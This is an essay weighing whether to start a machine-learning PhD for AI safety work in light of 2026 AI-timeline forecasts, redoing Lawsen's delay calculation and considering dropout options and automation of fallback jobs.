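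Wehner and Chughtai also reverse the fallback argument by presenting the PhD itself as a fallback for people who can't yet get a safety job. Wehner suggests trying for safety jobs and fellowships first, and says that mid-to-high-tier PhD programs are often easier to get into. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* similarly says that because many paths don't require a PhD, starting one before checking whether you can go straight into safety work looks like a mistake. Chughtai is less confident that the PhD will be available, because machine learning programs have become very competitive. A commenter said that several British doctoral training centers accept around 10 percent of applicants.

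These people give up much less by doing a PhD, since they aren't turning down a safety job. Many would otherwise do independent research on short grants, and Chughtai makes a good case that a PhD is better, with about as much freedom and far more stable funding. Others could take an ordinary industry job. The fallback argument is especially weak for them, because the job they would turn down to enroll is much the same as the one they would fall back on five years later. They need a different reason to do the PhD. One of Wehner's readers suggested that a PhD is the easiest way for people without a doctorate to get paid to do research.

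## What short timelines do to the argument

A student who starts in the fall of 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033 in the United States, or in 2031 in Britain. The degree's value by then depends a lot on which of Todd's three scenarios comes true. In the fastest, which he described to 80,000 Hours in May 2026, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and much more general AI follows around 2028 to 2030. In the second, limits on computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s, about when the student graduates. In the third, adding computing power becomes too expensive and progress stalls, possibly for decades. Todd called this last scenario increasingly unlikely in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from the same month.

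### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasters have since moved toward the fastest scenario. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously estimated a 50 percent chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029.

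The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields might still be slow, for example because companies need data they can't collect quickly. The objection is reasonable, but it won't reassure someone considering an ML PhD, because the degree trains people to do AI research.

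Other forecasts are spread over decades. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Patel that there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI will set off an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20 percent, with a median of 2040 for full automation. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. That survey asked when most of the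 panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

### Whether the decision depends on timelines

In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours says that whether to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It gives four reasons:

- People differ so much in how well a given path suits them that a good fit probably adds more impact than a delay takes away.
- Forecasts are very uncertain, which lowers the expected cost of waiting.
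- Students can do useful research during the degree, and the first years of any career go largely on learning the basics.
- A student who learns that there is less time than expected can drop out.

The review treats transformative AI as plausible "by the end of the 2030s". A PhD looks like much less of a gamble if transformative AI arrives then than if it arrives in 2028. The point about uncertainty has also become weaker. Uncertainty helps the case for a PhD when it makes later dates more likely, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. That doesn't prove that today's forecasts are too slow, but it is a poor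 reason to move them later.

The review refers readers to *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), in which Alex Lawsen, then an 80,000 Hours adviser, estimated how much value a career loses if it is delayed. Lawsen used a question about the arrival of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was July 2027, but forecasters gave a 41 percent chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9 percent chance that something already met the question's definition. If that 9 percent is excluded and work after AGI is worthless, a person who delays their career by six years keeps 41/91 of its value, or 45 percent. The delay is worthwhile if it multiplies their impact by about 2.2.

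Lawsen thought that people should flatten the forecast further, because nobody can predict AGI reliably, and that fit would usually matter more than the result. One of two commenters who disagreed, Tristan Cook, argued that fewer people should do PhDs as timelines shorten, so a person needs a better fit to justify one. Lawsen replied that deciding centrally how many people should take each path usually isn't a sensible way to allocate talent. This doesn't really answer Cook, since individuals can also set a higher bar for their own fit.

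The other critic was Todd himself, who said that Lawsen had understated the reasons for urgency. The calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens, but Todd argued that early work can be worth far more:

- The AI safety community was probably growing by 40 percent or more a year, and might still be growing by 10 to 20 percent when the danger arrived. An extra year of work on building that community could therefore be worth 3 to 10 times as much in 2023 as ten years later.
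- Some research has to happen in sequence. A hundred people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten.
- If the community can do more good in worlds with short timelines, it should put extra effort into them. With equal chances of short, medium and long timelines, it might put 70 percent of its effort into the short ones.

Todd agreed that moving the median AGI forecast from 25 years to 20 would change little. But he thought the decision could be quite sensitive to the chance of AGI within ten years, which is the part of the forecast that has since changed.

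Lawsen replied that the calculation also left out factors that favor the PhD. Work after AGI probably isn't worthless. People who work just before AGI will have a better idea of what it looks like. Research leads may become more useful as the field grows, if most newcomers need direction. A PhD replaces the most junior years of a career, which are probably not the most productive. Todd accepted that some work gains value closer to AGI. Neither estimated the net effect, so the 2.2 could be too high or too low.

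### Redoing the calculation

The same method works with newer forecasts and a graduation date of fall 2032, but most of these forecasts give only a limit on the probability. For example, Todd told 80,000 Hours that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, so the chance that it is still ahead in 2032 is below 40 percent. The figure for Erdil assumes that the probability rises evenly from 20 percent before 2029 to 50 percent at the median of 2040, although those two numbers describe slightly different events.

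| Forecast | Chance that the event is still ahead at graduation | Increase in impact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | about 70% | about 1.4 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | over 50% | under 2 times |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | 45% | 2.2 times |
| Kokotajlo | under 50% | over 2 times |
| Clark | under 40% | over 2.5 times |

Someone who agrees with Erdil needs the PhD to make them about 40 percent more effective, while someone who agrees with Clark needs it to make them more than two and a half times as effective. A good program could well provide the smaller gain for a future research lead. The decision therefore seems to depend heavily on timelines, though fit might still matter more.

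Lawsen's method also favors the PhD by giving a career full value as long as it starts before AGI comes. Suppose instead that a career's value is proportional to the years worked before AGI, and that AGI is equally likely to come in the fall of 2030, 2033 or 2040. A person who starts safety work in the fall of 2027 gets 3, 6 or 13 years, an average of 7.3. If they do a PhD first and start in the fall of 2032, they get 0, 1 or 8 years, an average of 3. To break even, the PhD would have to make them 2.4 times as effective, compared with 1.5 under Lawsen's method. If research during the PhD is worth half as much per year as the work they would otherwise have done, the 2.4 falls to about 1.7. A student who can work on safety from the start of the PhD is therefore in a much better position than one whose supervisor wants them to work on something else.

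Todd's more recent advice supports a similar conclusion. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people should plan over roughly five to ten years, and that someone who spends a year becoming 20 percent more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years. By the same reasoning, a five-year PhD with no useful output would have to double a person's productivity for them to make up the lost work by 2037. If it raised their productivity by half, they would make it up by 2042.

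But younger people also have the most to gain from training. Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times more than a new graduate. He therefore thinks young people should generally aim at the medium scenario, even though they may be too late. This is a good argument for building career capital, but it isn't specific to a PhD, and the person in his example spent those ten years in a job.

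In a post that mainly gives Adam Gleave's views, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan estimate that becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. They write that this looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, which would leave about five years to work as a lead. One commenter warned that people confuse "in ten years" with "within ten years". If AI is likely to arrive within ten years, it could arrive in nine years or in one, so someone who trains for the first five may never use the training. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every world, and that if a PhD made someone's research three times better, they might do more good in half the time.

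Gleave's figure of five years is for learning the skill, by whatever route. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for training as a research lead at all, including as an independent researcher. They favor contributor jobs, for which Gleave and colleagues recommend joining a great engineering team instead of doing a PhD.

### Leaving early

80,000 Hours seems to have changed its advice on dropping out. In 2017, it warned that people who drop out "lose most of the value of the PhD", but in 2023 it called dropping out "relatively easy". Both can be true, because a student can easily leave and still have little to show for the time. The 2017 review also mentions two people who left their PhDs and quickly found valuable machine learning engineering jobs, so dropping out needn't be a disaster. The Chicago student who left for ByteDance did extremely well, but the department head told Sternlicht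 that this was a star student. Dropouts like these are the ones people hear about, and those in the Canadian census study, who were not all in machine learning, fared much worse.

A student would also have to notice in time to switch. Lawsen observed that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, but that if timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch. Kokotajlo's group went from even odds before 2029, at its most bullish, to expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A student who reacts to news like that, before AGI arrives, may have only a year or so to find a safety job and do something useful in it. Todd says that some people make such a move in a few months, but that many of the jobs are very competitive.

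Leaving a PhD can be hard even when the reasons are clear. Wehner writes in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* that students stay because quitting feels like failing or letting people down. Before starting the PhD, Wehner decided to reassess it later and leave if it wasn't working, and found that this made it easier to decide to quit. Anyone who enrolls partly because they can leave should make a similar plan, including what evidence about AI would make them go.

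Leaving early also undermines the fallback argument. On the pay assumptions used earlier, a student who drops out after two years has given up about $220,000. In an American program, they will have spent much of that time in classes, and they will leave without the doctorate that research and government employers value. The option to leave makes a PhD less risky for someone's safety career, but someone who leaves mostly falls back on jobs they could have had without enrolling.

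### If AI automates the fallback jobs

The fallback career has to last long enough to make up the pay lost to the PhD. At the moderate premium in the earlier example, that would take a 2032 graduate until 2050, whereas a top job would do it by 2035. If full automation ended the moderate premium in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, the expected gain by then would be $240,000, less than half of the $550,000 in lost pay.

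However, pay might rise before it falls. Todd told 80,000 Hours that automating part of a job often increases both wages and employment. Radiologists, for example, spend only about a third of their time analyzing images, and the United States has more of them than before, earning around $500,000 on average. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that teller employment rose for another 20 years. It fell a lot once customers could bank on their phones.

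Todd expects something similar in AI research. As AI takes over more of the work, the parts that still need people become the bottleneck and gain value, probably until AI can do nearly everything. Engineers already say they are busier because they have to review so much code from their AI agents. If this continues into the 2030s, a new PhD who can judge which results to trust might earn more than today's graduates. But Todd also expects many organizations to employ fewer junior workers and more managers, and a new PhD may have little management experience.

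The change could also be sudden. In Todd's example, AI can do 0.5 percent of a job in the first year and gets eight times better each year, so it can do 4 percent in the second year, 32 percent in the third and practically everything in the fourth. A student who checked in the second year would find a healthy job market and could still graduate into a terrible one. The good salaries of 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the job market in 2032.

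If AI automates research completely, the safety plan and the research fallback could fail together. In the earlier formula, *p* would be close to 1 for someone who had planned to do research, but the PhD would add little to their other options, because companies would no longer need people for the work it trains them to do. Much of quantitative finance and software engineering would probably be automated too.

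AI policy might be a more durable fallback. Todd says there is a huge need for people in policy and government, and the degree helps somewhat there. But he also says people can move into such roles in a couple of months without a background in AI. Someone who expects AI to automate research soon would usually do better to try policy now than to keep it as a fallback for 2032.

People who want a fallback for their own security may not need one after full automation. Todd argues that if humanity avoids catastrophe, society could become 100 or 1,000 times richer and meet everyone's material needs. That depends on how society shares the wealth, and he expects AI to increase inequality in the long run because owning capital will matter more than working. A person who accepts this has a reason to earn and save before automation, which is difficult on a student's stipend. People who plan to earn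 to give also have a reason to earn early. Todd thinks donations can do a lot over the next few years. For example, METR told him it had about 30 amazing projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. A person who starts work in 2027 could help pay for some of the others, while a student who plans to donate from 2032 might be too late.

If progress stalls instead, the fallback career could last for decades. But in Todd's scenario, progress stalls because companies can no longer afford more computing power, perhaps because their revenue disappoints. AI companies might then hire fewer researchers and pay them less, which would probably shrink the premium for an ML PhD. The fallback would be worth most if progress continued but left important work for people well into the 2040s. That is possible on Erdil's forecast and very unlikely on Kokotajlo's.

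Automation could also weaken the alternative to a PhD, since people with only a bachelor's degree in computer science already struggle to find work. If a person could earn only $80,000 a year without the PhD, rather than the $150,000 assumed earlier, five years on a $40,000 annual stipend would cost them $200,000 instead of $550,000. For them, a funded PhD can be a sensible way to wait out a bad market for junior workers. But people who can get into a strong program are less likely to be in that position, and they would still have to find a first job in 2032, when AI may be able to do far more of the work.
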